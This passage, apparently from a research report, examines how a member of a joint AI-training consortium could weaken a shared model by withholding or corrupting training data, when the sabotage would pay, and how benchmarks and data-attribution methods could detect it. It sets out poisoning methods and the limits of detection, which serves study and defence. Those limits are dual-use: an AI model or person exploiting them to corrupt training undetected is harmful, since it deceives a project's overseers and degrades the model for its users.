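In well-trained chess models, t was about 0.015. Suppose t were the same for toxicology, and the joint model would have had a 90% chance of answering a question correctly, or odds of 9. If the member with 60% of the field's data withholds it, f is 0.4. The odds fall to 9 × 0.415/1.015, or about 3.7, and the probability of a correct answer falls to 79%. If only a tenth of the field's data remained, the probability would fall to about 50%.

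The log odds of a test's overall score move less than those of a typical question. When the odds of a correct answer fall by 60% on every question, the model's chances barely change on questions it was almost certain to get right or wrong. In chess, the log odds of the overall score moved only 0.55 to 0.67 times as far as those of a typical position. The last column of the table applies that correction.

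| Retained fraction | One question that started at 90% | Whole test that started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 86% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 79% | 83–85% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 68–73% |
| 0 | 12% | 35–47% |

These numbers illustrate how a chess result might apply to another field. They are based on the assumption that the missing data is spread evenly over the field, as it was in the experiment. A real institution is more likely to be the only source on some topics and to have nothing on others. Withholding the same 60% of the data would do far more damage if the member's documents were the only ones on 60% of the topics. In that case, f would be 0 for those topics and 1 for the rest. If every question started at 90%, the average would fall to 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 90%, or 43%.

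Training on one topic may not help with another. In chess, a check by a knight can't be blocked, so the player has to move the king or capture the knight. Marosi and Antal took a small model whose training data had included no checks and trained it on replies to knight checks. In new positions with knight checks, the probability it gave to legal moves rose from 57% to 90%. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, that probability fell from 39% to 35%.

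### What the rest of the corpus teaches

The value of t varies by field. It is probably high for cyber defence, where ordinary programming text helps, and low for a rare class of poisons. Data on neighbouring subjects affects t most. When Marosi and Antal also left out positions where a careless move would expose the king, t fell by 63%, compared with about a third when they left out a similar number of random positions. A member would therefore do more damage if it withheld its data on neighbouring subjects as well as on the field itself.

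Corpus support also shrinks as training goes on. In chess it fell from about 0.15 in weak models to 0.015 in good ones, because the odds rose fivefold in the fully trained models but only 1.5-fold in models trained without the replies. With t at 0.15, keeping a tenth of the data would leave the toxicology answer at 66% instead of 50%. This would explain why Rathi and Radford saw a larger penalty in larger models.

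An evenly spread gap can do only limited damage, however. With f at 0.4, the odds can't fall below 40% of their original value, no matter how small t becomes. The damage keeps growing as the model improves only when f is close to zero.

A project might also compensate for missing data by giving more weight to what is left. In the chess experiments, keeping a tenth of the replies to check had almost exactly the same effect as keeping them all and giving each a tenth of the weight. That suggests the total weight matters more than the variety of examples, and a project can raise the weight by repeating documents. But repetition can't restore facts that appeared only in the missing documents, which is a bigger problem in toxicology than in chess, where every reply to check follows the same few rules.

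### Where the relation fits badly

The predictions for chess were good, with a typical error of 0.04 in log odds for models of 9.7 million parameters and 0.09 for models of 64 million. Marosi and Antal also tested models of 7 billion parameters that kept 30% of their training on the capitals of countries. The error for these models was 0.14, less than half the difference between two training runs with different random starting points.

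The fit was much worse for other skills. The errors were between 0.26 and 0.80 for five skills across the board game Othello, written formulas for molecules, and English grammar, and 1.7 for a task of closing nested brackets. An error of 1.7 would turn the 79% in the example into 40%.

The relation tended to understate the loss in the cases that matter most here. It did so for the bracket task and for three skills that models could not learn at all from the rest of the corpus. For two skills that they could partly learn, it overstated the loss by a smaller amount. Marosi and Antal got better fits, with errors of 0.10 to 0.42, by adjusting the formula to each skill, but this requires results from models already trained without the data.

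Withholding whole documents seems to work much like withholding single replies. Removing entire games that contained a check gave 78% to 87% of the effect. The smooth curve still might not hold for rare facts, which disappeared abruptly below a threshold in Gu and colleagues' experiments.

### Recovery when the data returns

Models learned the missing skill quickly once its data was restored. To learn to escape check, the most thoroughly trained chess models needed only 0.10% to 0.78% of the tokens that a new model would need, or 3.1% to 7.5% counting the preparatory steps for restarting training.

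Models trained only on games without a check still had most of the skill needed to reply to one. They ranked the human player's reply highest among the legal moves in 65% to 68% of cases, compared with 68% to 71% for fully trained models. Models trained without the replies mainly lacked the rule that a player in check must deal with it first. One gave 48% of its probability to moves that would have been legal if the king had not been in check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model.

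To check whether this head start was specific to the real rule, Marosi and Antal taught the same models a scrambled version in which each reply stood for a different move. The models that already played chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled version as the real one, while new models learned both equally fast.

The experiment closest to a joint project's problem used Rust, a programming language. Marosi and Antal trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text with 97% of the Rust removed. It predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time, compared with 76% for a model trained on unfiltered text. They then continued training on unfiltered text.

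| Share of the gap closed | Tokens after Rust returned | Tokens the unfiltered model first needed | Ratio | Ratio including Rust seen earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 9.4 million | 450 million | 2.1% | 28% |
| Three quarters | 40 million | 1.20 billion | 3.4% | 13% |
| Nine tenths | 341 million | 2.59 billion | 13% | 18% |

The 2.1% understates what the repair required, because the filter had left 3% of the Rust in place. The last column adds what the model had learned from that remaining Rust. Still, only about 0.22% of the unfiltered text was Rust, so the model closed half of the gap after roughly 21,000 new Rust tokens, the length of a few long articles.

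The ability to write working code took much longer to recover. At the start of the repair, 18% of the filtered model's answers to 212 programming tasks compiled, meaning that a computer could turn them into a program, compared with 45% of the unfiltered model's. After 126 million tokens, well after three quarters of the gap in predicting terms had closed, the filtered model's figure was only 20%. It reached 37% after 500 million tokens, when the unfiltered model was at 41%. A project that tested its repaired model with a quiz on terminology would conclude much too early that the repair had worked. This was a single run, but 11 of 12 smaller models trained without astronomy, Rust or Chinese data also closed half of their gap with 1.9% to 7.5% of the tokens first needed.

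Models needed less training to recover the more they had learned while the data was withheld. When 7-billion-parameter models resumed training on the text about capitals, the latest checkpoints in two runs needed 1.1% and 1.8% of the original tokens. Somewhat earlier checkpoints needed 11% to 22%, and the three earliest in each run did not recover within the test. In Dong's experiments, by contrast, models that had trained too long without the relevant text could no longer learn the skill. The results may differ because ordinary text about countries keeps teaching a model things that help with capitals, while the skill Dong tested perhaps got no such help.

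A model's score when the withheld data was restored barely predicted how hard the model was to repair. Among models that scored near the bottom, the one with the higher score was easier to repair in 53% of pairs, which is barely better than chance. The score that a model with full data would have had at the same stage of training was a much better predictor, correct in 85% of pairs. A very low toxicology score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model will be hard to repair.

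### Knowledge that did not come back

O'Brien and colleagues got a very different result. Their filtered models still fell short of the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology papers. Marosi and Antal point out that this fine-tuning used only 0.055% as many tokens as the original training, whereas their own Rust repair used 13%.

That can't be the whole explanation, because all 300 million tokens were on the missing subject and the Rust model needed only about 21,000. The difference more likely comes from the kind of knowledge involved. Training on other programming languages already gives a model most of what it needs for Rust. The biology test required specialist facts that a model can't infer from general biology, such as the mutations that appeared when a flu virus spread between mammals. A member's unique data on a class of poisons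 would probably be more like the biology data than the Rust data.

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models on medical articles until the models' average loss on medical text matched that of the unfiltered ones. Larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their original training. But matching an average loss is easier than recovering particular facts, for the same reason that the Rust model learned the terms before it could write the programs.

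The amount of data restored also matters. When Marosi and Antal gave chess models only a tenth of the missing replies, 5 of 13 reached the target. Small chess models that had kept 3% of the replies from the start needed a quarter as much further training as models that had kept none.

### Who gains from a cheap repair

The other members benefit from cheap repair if they can find comparable data elsewhere. They could continue training the existing model instead of paying for a new one, and a quick recovery would suggest that missing data had caused the problem. In the worked example, the member withholds 30 billion of the field's 50 billion tokens. If toxicology behaved like Rust, and the model would have needed all 50 billion to learn the field, about 1 billion tokens would close half of the gap and 6.6 billion would close nine tenths. Specialist data is expensive to make, but it costs less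 than training. O'Brien and colleagues put the cost of the hazardous-knowledge test and its accompanying datasets, which cover biology, chemistry and cyber security, at over $200,000.

If the member has the only copy of the data, the member has the advantage. It can fine-tune its own copy of the joint model on that data and recover most of the skill, while its partners' copies remain weak in the domain. It may not need to train at all. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a biology abstract along with each question, and the models answered about as well as unfiltered ones. A member could likewise give the joint model its own documents whenever it needed them.

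Private repair also makes sabotage worthwhile at a higher risk of exposure, because it reduces M, the member's own loss from the weaker model. With the same invented values, cutting M from 2 to 0.5 would raise the probability of exposure below which sabotage is worthwhile from 7.5% to (5 − 0.5)/40, or 11.25%. A project could prevent private fine-tuning by withholding the parameters and only letting members send questions to the model, but members could still attach documents to those questions.

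Easy repair therefore makes withholding data less attractive when others can replace the data and more attractive when they can't. It also gives the partners a reason to keep negotiating after training, because data that arrives late may still be nearly as valuable.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a commercial model near the frontier released in October 2026. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training data to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Its failure rate doubled, and its log odds of success fell by 0.80. The model kept most of its hacking skill, presumably because it could learn much of it from ordinary programming data.

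The fall in the score is consistent with the experiments, but one comparison between two versions of a product is weaker evidence. Marosi and Antal trained many models that differed only in the missing data, and used random removals as a control. A single pair of scores doesn't show how much two training runs would differ by chance, and it isolates the effect of the missing material only if Moonshot kept everything else the same. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the announcement was a launch post, not a technical report. Outsiders can now test the released model, but to check the fall they would also need the version that scored 90.5%.

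The model's predecessor, Kimi K3, can't replace that version in the comparison. K3 scored 33% on the same test, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with substantially more computing power spent on post-training. Someone comparing only those two models would have seen the hacking score more than double and could not have told that missing data had lowered the new model's score by 9.5 points.

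## Telling a real benchmark drop from noise

A low toxicology score is a reason to investigate. Before a joint project blames anyone, it has to establish the baseline for comparison and whether chance could explain the drop.

### Choosing the baseline

A joint project probably can't afford to train a full-size matched control, and the previous model is a crude baseline, so it may have to rely on a forecast from smaller models. Such forecasts work well for broad averages. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used models of 190 million to 3.2 billion parameters to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model. Their prediction for the average of 30 benchmarks was off by only 1.0 point. But a project looking for damage in one field needs forecasts for single subjects, where the errors were often much larger: 7.7 points on medical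 exam questions, 7.7 on short programming tasks and 8.4 on a set of school science questions.

Newer methods predict benchmark scores somewhat more accurately. The neural network described in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) has an average error of 2.0 points across 66 tasks, compared with 3.6 for a standard fitted curve. But *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that scores closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of the cases reviewed, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

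A forecast can also hide the damage if the small models trained on the suspect contribution too, because their scores already include its effect and the large model will perform as predicted. The small models therefore have to leave the contribution out, which makes them small matched controls. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), another Ai2 project, suggests how far to trust such controls. It trained models on 25 different corpora. Comparing two corpora using 150-million-parameter models identified the better one for 1-billion-parameter models about 80% of the time. The mistakes presumably came mostly from corpora of similar quality, but one member's contribution may also make only a small difference.

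### The choice of questions

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that someone could ask about a field. If a model would answer a fraction p of all such questions correctly, its score on n randomly chosen ones has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model's true accuracy is 70%, its score on a 200-question test has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 3.2 points. About two thirds of such tests would give a score within 3.2 points of the true figure. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error of 4.6 points, so a fall from 70% to 67% would be very weak evidence of a real drop.

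Suppose the project wants to detect a 3-point drop 80% of the time, and accepts a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. With different questions for each model, the number it needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p)/d²

where d is the drop, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution for those two error rates. This gives about 3,660 questions per model.

Testing both models on the same questions is much more efficient, because an unusually easy or hard set then affects both. Only questions that exactly one model gets right reveal a difference between them. If these make up 10% of the test, the variance per question is 0.10 − d² instead of 2p(1 − p), and about 860 questions are enough.

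The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test in 1947 that can be used to compare two models on the same questions. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) adapted it to language models in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. If exactly one of the two models is right on 86 of 860 questions (10%), a 3-point drop could mean that the old model is right on 56 of those and the new one on 30. If the models were equally good, each of the 86 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this bad for the new model would occur less than 0.5% of the time.

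Two separately trained models probably disagree on more than 10% of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p). At an accuracy p of 70%, that is 0.21, which raises the number of questions needed to about 1,830, and few specialist fields have a test that long.

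Asking each model the same question several times and averaging the results also makes smaller differences detectable. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that two models scoring about 50% must differ by 11 points to be statistically distinguishable if the analysis ignores that they answered the same questions. A paired analysis lowers this to 8 points, and combining it with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

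These calculations treat the questions as a sample. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar ones, and notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. A consortium should care about accuracy on the wider population, since users will ask their own questions.

### Differences between training runs

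A paired test can show that one trained model is worse than another, but not that the training data made it worse. Training starts from random parameters and goes through the documents in random order, both determined by a number called the random seed. Two runs on identical data with different seeds therefore produce different models.

Magnusson and colleagues trained each of their 1-billion-parameter models with three seeds. For some corpora, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 points on most tasks. Averages over many tasks vary less. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model had average scores between 54.0% and 54.5%, but their scores on a grammar test spanned 1.6 points. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* repeated the last tenth of a run with three different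 sets of documents. The average score varied by 0.2 points and the score on a common-sense test by 1.7.

Adding benchmark questions does not remove the variation between training runs. If runs differ by a standard deviation of 1 point in true accuracy, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Even with unlimited questions, comparing one run with another would then reliably detect only drops of about 4 points or more. If the standard deviation between runs were 2 points, the limit would be about 8 points, and detecting a 3-point drop would take at least seven runs with the contribution and seven without it, which is conceivable only for small models.

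Post-training also adds variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only the fine-tuning seed moved scores on a 1,000-question test by about twice the 3.4-point sampling error. The researchers concluded that they had been reporting differences too small to distinguish from noise on their test.

A project that can't do repeat runs can roughly estimate the noise by testing checkpoints from the end of its one run. Scores for a 1-billion-parameter model ranged over 1.7 points on the school science test during the last 30 checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues also trained 20 models with different seeds or document orders, and found that benchmarks with large swings between checkpoints also varied most between runs. Even for a 32-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation between checkpoints was 1.2% of the average score on MMLU and 3.7% on HumanEval.

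However, comparing neighbouring checkpoints can't show that a whole run has gone unusually badly. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) examined 50 training runs of small models and found them mostly consistent, with a few outliers. One of Tian and Rizoiu's truthfully trained controls also did far worse than expected, so a single bad run is weak evidence against a contributor.

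Heineman and colleagues found that recording the probability a model gives to the correct answer, instead of counting right answers, greatly reduces the noise. They divided the spread in scores across different models by the variation in one model's score between checkpoints. For 1-billion-parameter models on the medical exam, using probabilities raised this ratio from 3.5 to 29.5.

### Prompts, grading and leaked questions

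Small changes in how testers word a question can lower a benchmark score more than a moderately damaging contribution does. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, stray characters and rewordings to six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The worst typo or spacing change lowered the average score of Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.5 points and that of GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, by 9.3. Using the same prompts for the models being compared does not fully solve the problem, because models react differently to the same change. A single type of change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases.

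Ordinary changes in a prompt's wording can shift a benchmark score. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), four versions of the prompt produced MMLU scores between 83.9% and 85.3%. When an AI model grades the answers, the choice of grader can matter much more. On a safety benchmark, it accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Adding questions narrows the usual error bars but doesn't reduce this error. If a project has changed its grader since the last model, it should regrade the old model's answers with the new one before comparing scores.

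Rerunning the same model also adds a little noise. When Kübler and colleagues ran an identical model twice, 1.3% of its answers changed between right and wrong, and up to 2.8% changed with different hardware or software. These changes mostly cancelled out, so the overall score on a suite of about 25,000 questions moved by no more than 0.14 points.

Leaked test questions can distort a comparison in either direction. If the old model had seen some of the questions in training and the new one had not, the score could fall without any loss of skill. If the questions leaked into the new model's data, a good score could hide a real loss. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI finding that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, increasingly reflected whether models had trained on the software projects in the test. A joint project would have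 to search both models' training data for the questions, which is difficult if its members do not share their documents.

### Searching many fields at once

A consortium that doesn't know where the damage might be will probably test every field it can, and some will look worse by chance. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) shows that 60 tests at the 5% level produce about three false alarms even if nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

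The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. A field then counts as worse only if a drop that large would occur by chance less than 0.083% of the time. This keeps the risk of any false alarm below 5%, but the paired test now needs about 1,930 questions per field instead of 860, or about 116,000 in total.

The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the fields it flags. It ranks the fields by p-value, smallest first, and compares the first p-value with 5%/60, the second with 2 × 5%/60, and so on. It then flags every field up to and including the last one that meets its threshold. This finds more of the declines than Bonferroni when many fields have declined, but if a contributor has damaged only one, that field usually has to meet the same threshold as under Bonferroni.

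The Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections both miss many real effects when tests are small. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports simulations with 15 to 1,000 right-or-wrong questions. Bonferroni gave a false alarm in 2.3% of them and detected a real effect in 21%. Benjamini–Hochberg gave a false alarm in 2.5% and detected a real effect in 26%.

Kübler and colleagues propose a test for damage confined to one benchmark. It adjusts each benchmark's drop for the benchmark's size, then compares the largest drop with simulations of the largest drop expected by chance. In their simulations, this test worked best when only one benchmark was affected, while pooling all the questions worked best for a broad decline.

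A project can avoid much of the penalty for testing many fields by naming a few in advance, such as those in which one member supplies most of the data. It can also search for drops with one set of questions and confirm any it finds with a fresh set. A bad training run could still explain a confirmed drop, because both sets test the same model.

The table combines these effects for a model with 70% accuracy, assuming that the two models disagree on 10% of shared questions.

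| Comparison | Smallest drop detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 200 different questions for each model | about 13 points |
| 200 shared questions | about 6 points |
| 860 shared questions | 3 points |
| 860 shared questions, allowing for a 1-point standard deviation between runs | 5 points |
| The same, when searching 60 fields | about 7 points |

The first three rows concern only whether the new model is worse. The last two also account for random variation between training runs, which a project has to do before it attributes a drop to the data.

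### Damage outside the test

Suppose a field has 10,000 important facts and a contributor's documents have corrupted the model's knowledge of 100 of them. A test of 200 random facts would include two of those 100 on average, with a 13% chance of including none. The score would fall by about 1 point, well within its standard error of 3.2 points. General benchmarks are even less likely to reveal the corruption, as in the example of MMLU and the spleen.

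Longer tests aren't always less noisy. Heineman and colleagues found that the benefit of adding questions often levelled off after about 1,000. A set of more than 30,000 questions written by an AI model was noisier than 300 questions from an established science test. They could also compare models more reliably using only 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects. But a project that dropped the other 41 to reduce noise might no longer test the subject in which a contributor had weakened the model.

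Many existing benchmarks have also become too easy. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close together near its ceiling that their differences could be chance. Of the 60 benchmarks they studied, 29 showed high or very high saturation. If a model falls from 98% to 97% on 200 questions, it makes 50% more mistakes, but that is only two more wrong answers, which could be chance. A saturated benchmark can still reveal severe damage, such as a fall from 98% to 90%.

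Larger benchmarks were less saturated, and so were expert-written ones when compared with others of the same age. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. In a joint project, secrecy also serves to keep the questions out of the members' training data.

NIST (2026) has begun a programme that could serve as a template. Outside organisations supply unpublished datasets and tasks, and NIST, as a neutral third party, runs other developers' AI models on them. The programme started in July with three tests and results for one model, and NIST aims to expand it to hundreds of tests.

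In a joint project, several members could each write a secret toxicology test and give it to an independent body. If the model scored 85% on the main data supplier's test but 70% on tests from two other members, the supplier's data and answer key might share an error. The other two tests might also be harder, so the organisers would need to run all three on models that never saw the supplier's data. Outside experts should check the answer keys too, since a member could use a faulty test to make a partner look guilty of sabotage.

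### How much sabotage benchmarks would catch

Benchmarks are most likely to reveal sabotage when it causes a large drop in a field that has its own test. O'Brien and colleagues' model dropped 7.6 points when nearly all hazardous biology was removed from its training data, and Kimi K3.1 Pro dropped 9.5 points on its hacking test. With 860 shared questions and a good control, a project would probably notice either drop. Withholding 60% of a field's data might lower the score by 5 to 7 points, according to the chess-based estimate. That would be close to the limit of what the project could detect, especially if it had to check 60 fields. The project would miss a handful of false facts unless someone happened to ask about them.

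These estimates assume a matched control, which a frontier project is unlikely to have. If the project instead relied on a forecast that was off by 7.7 points, as the medical exam forecast was, even the loss of nearly all the hazardous biology could be mistaken for an ordinary forecasting error.

Benchmarks might still deter a contributor without being this reliable. In the earlier example with invented values, sabotage was no longer worthwhile once the chance of exposure exceeded 7.5%. But the project must connect a lower score to one member's data before it can expose anyone.

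## Tests of methods that trace behaviour to documents

Once a project has confirmed that its model is weak in toxicology, it can try to trace the model's answers to the training documents that influenced them. Data attribution methods estimate how much each document contributed to a particular answer. A joint project knows who supplied each document, so a reliable method would also identify the member responsible. Researchers have tested these methods on models where they already knew which documents were responsible.

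### Influence functions

Influence functions use the finished model to estimate how it would have differed if it had been trained without a given document. Measuring this directly would mean retraining the model without that document, which would take too much compute to repeat for billions of documents.

The calculation starts with a query, which is a question together with one answer to it. The gradient of the loss on the query is a list with one number per parameter, showing how fast the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. The training document has a gradient too. The influence score combines them:

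score = (gradient on the query) · H⁻¹ (gradient on the document)

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives describing how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying the document's gradient by the inverse of H estimates how far the parameters would shift without the document. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, which converts that shift into a change in the loss on the query. Dividing the score by the number of training documents gives the estimated rise in that loss if developers removed the document. A positive score means the document made the answer more likely.

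For example, a model might have a single parameter, its estimate of a compound's melting point. It trains on nine correct readings of 100°C and one bad reading of 110°C, and its loss is half the squared error. It settles on the average, 101. The query is the true value, 100, so its gradient is 101 − 100 = 1. The bad reading's gradient is 101 − 110 = −9, and H is 1, so the score is −9. Dividing by the ten readings gives a prediction that removing the bad one would lower the loss on the query by 0.9. The loss would actually fall by 0.5, to zero. The formula gets the direction right but predicts nearly twice the actual drop, because it treats a curved loss as a straight line.

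For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have 49 billion billion entries, so practical methods simplify it. EK-FAC approximates H separately for each layer. TRAK uses random projection to compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, then treats the model as linear.

Other methods use information from the training process instead of only the final model. TracIn multiplies the two gradients at several checkpoints and adds up the results, without using H. SOURCE divides training into a few segments and treats conditions within each as constant. MAGIC works backwards through every training step.

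Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared four methods in *Bergson*, using GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They retrained the model 400 times on different subsets of the data and measured how well each method's predictions correlated with the resulting changes. A correlation of 1 means a method ranked the changes perfectly, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

| Method | What it uses | Correlation with retraining |
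|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few segments of training | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Final model, with H approximated layer by layer | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

These methods are also limited by the computing they need. According to *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024), ranking every pre-training document for one query takes about as much computing as pre-training itself. A joint project could score only the suspect field. In the earlier worked example, the field had 50 billion of 10 trillion tokens, so scoring it for one query would take about 0.5% of the computing used in training. For the $6.6 billion run that Abecassis and colleagues project, that would be about $33 million, which is a lot for an investigation but far less than the cost of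 a full-size matched control.

A project could also save compressed gradients during training. Nautiyal (2026), in *Traceprop*, did this while fine-tuning two models. It added 2.6% to the training time of the 1-billion-parameter model and 11.3% to that of the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

### Tracing invented facts

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark to find out when attribution fails. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, which it could have learned only from their documents. In one task, the facts were about 50 made-up functions, each of which always returned one fixed value. They wrote between 1 and 50 differently worded documents about each function, then asked the model about the functions in a format that none of the documents used.

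The researchers measured each method's recall. For a fact with 50 documents, recall is the share of those documents that appear among the method's 50 highest-ranked documents. Random guessing would give a recall of about 0.02.

TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50, while EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient-based methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. In a second task, with invented rules for sorting objects, no gradient-based method scored above 0.32.

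A contributor whose error appears throughout an archive may therefore be harder to trace than one with a single bad document. Fifty documents is also a small number compared with the 200 altered examples Peng and colleagues used to corrupt one fact.

Yu and colleagues also added one-line lookalike documents, which copied the format of the test question and ended in the same value but described a different function. TRAK's recall dropped to almost zero, and EK-FAC's also fell. In a joint project, an honest member whose documents are written in the same style as the test could rank high among the suspects.

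Simple word matching did well throughout the tests by Yu and colleagues. They used BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives more weight to rare words. It worked because each function had a unique name. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports that attribution beat word matching for facts with consistently wrong answers in the training data, where the overlap in wording was less useful.

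A coherent error in toxicology is more like the *DATE-LM* case, because the right and wrong documents both name the same compound. But if the documents state the error as a fact, a sensible first step would be for an investigator to search for the compound and read the results, which takes almost no effort.

### Why the right documents score low

Only a few words in a document usually state the fact in question, and the standard methods average over all of its words. Yu and colleagues found that the usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives a word probability p, then

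gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds loss

where the log-odds loss is −ln(p/(1−p)). Once a model has learned a fact well, it might give the key word a probability of 0.99, which shrinks that word's gradient to 1% of its log-odds value. An irrelevant word with a probability of 0.2 keeps 80%. The better the model has learned from a document, the less the crucial words count towards the document's score.

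Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds loss and scored each document only by its highest-scoring tokens. They tested these changes on the simplest method, which multiplies the two gradients and leaves out H, with 50 documents per fact and lookalikes present. Recall was 0.01 with neither change, 0.30 when they counted only the top ten tokens, 0.35 when they changed only the loss, and 1.00 when they did both. Across six methods, the combination added between 35 and 72 percentage points on average.

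These gains are large for such a small change, but a joint project can't count on all of them. On a separate benchmark of real facts, the new loss still helped, but scoring only the top tokens made little difference. The best number of tokens also varied by task, and in a real investigation nobody knows the right answer needed to tune it. All the benchmark's questions had one-token answers, and the model learned the facts in fine-tuning rather than among trillions of other tokens.

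### From documents to a member

A project can identify the member that sent bad documents without finding all of them. Suppose a member supplies 60% of a field's documents, including all 50 that make a particular false claim. If nothing were wrong, about 30 of the 50 top-ranked documents on any question in the field would come from this member.

With EK-FAC's recall of 0.45, the top 50 would include about 22 of the bad documents. If the other 28 came from the field's contributors in proportion to their size, 17 of those would also be the member's, for a total of 39, clearly more than the 30 expected by chance. With a recall of 0.1, the total would be 32, which could easily be chance. The lookalike test suggests that a method's mistakes are not spread so evenly, so a real project would also have to test its method on questions that the model gets right.

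### A missing skill

A missing skill may have no source documents, even though a wrong answer can. Ruis and colleagues show that factual answers and mathematical skill depend on training data in different ways. They took 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions for each of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and used EK-FAC to score 5 million documents from the models' pre-training data for their influence on the answers.

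For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, even though some of the answers were in the collection. The influential documents instead showed how to do that type of problem. For 20 questions about the slope of a line, the 100 most influential documents included the method as code or formulas for 16 questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one.

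Individual documents usually influenced mathematical answers less than factual ones, and the same documents tended to influence answers to many questions of the same type. If a member's documents taught a faulty procedure, a project might therefore find them by scoring documents' influence on many wrong answers and looking for those that repeatedly score high.

The 5 million documents (2.5 billion tokens) were only a sample, so Ruis and colleagues could have missed rare documents that mattered a great deal. They think this is unlikely to explain the difference, partly because the documents that ranked highly were so relevant.

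Attribution can't score a document that a member never supplied. If the model can't calculate a safe dose because the member withheld its worked examples, the ranking will contain only weakly related documents. None of them caused the gap, but a careless investigator could blame whoever supplied them.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reverses the sign of the formula's main term to derive a variant that can estimate the effect of adding documents. A project could use this variant to score toxicology documents from elsewhere by how much they would help. A large predicted gain would suggest that the model lacks this kind of data, but not that any member has withheld such data.

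Dilution is also difficult to trace because its effect can be sudden. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, a model lost nearly all its knowledge of 720,000 people when the training data grew to cover 800,000. Influence functions estimate the effect of small changes, so they would probably miss a sudden loss. Investigators also have no false statement to use as a query, and the extra biographies were all accurate.

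### Following the whole training run

MAGIC's near-perfect result on GPT-2 came from a short fine-tuning run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC on models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Half of the training text came from the web, and the other half was four kinds of arithmetic text: worked examples, single sums, computer code and explanations in words.

In a full run of 30,518 steps with an 86-million-parameter model, the quantity that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. That compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and 44.7% of the scores were not usable numbers. When Lee and colleagues capped the growth, every score was a usable number, but the correlation with retraining was only 0.17 to 0.22, close to chance.

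Tracing worked much better over short stretches of training. In a 152-million-parameter model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99 for four windows of 100 steps. In the smaller model, it was −0.08 for a window of 400 steps, although longer windows there also meant smaller batches. A member's documents are normally spread over an entire run, so a project using short windows would measure their influence only at sampled points in the run.

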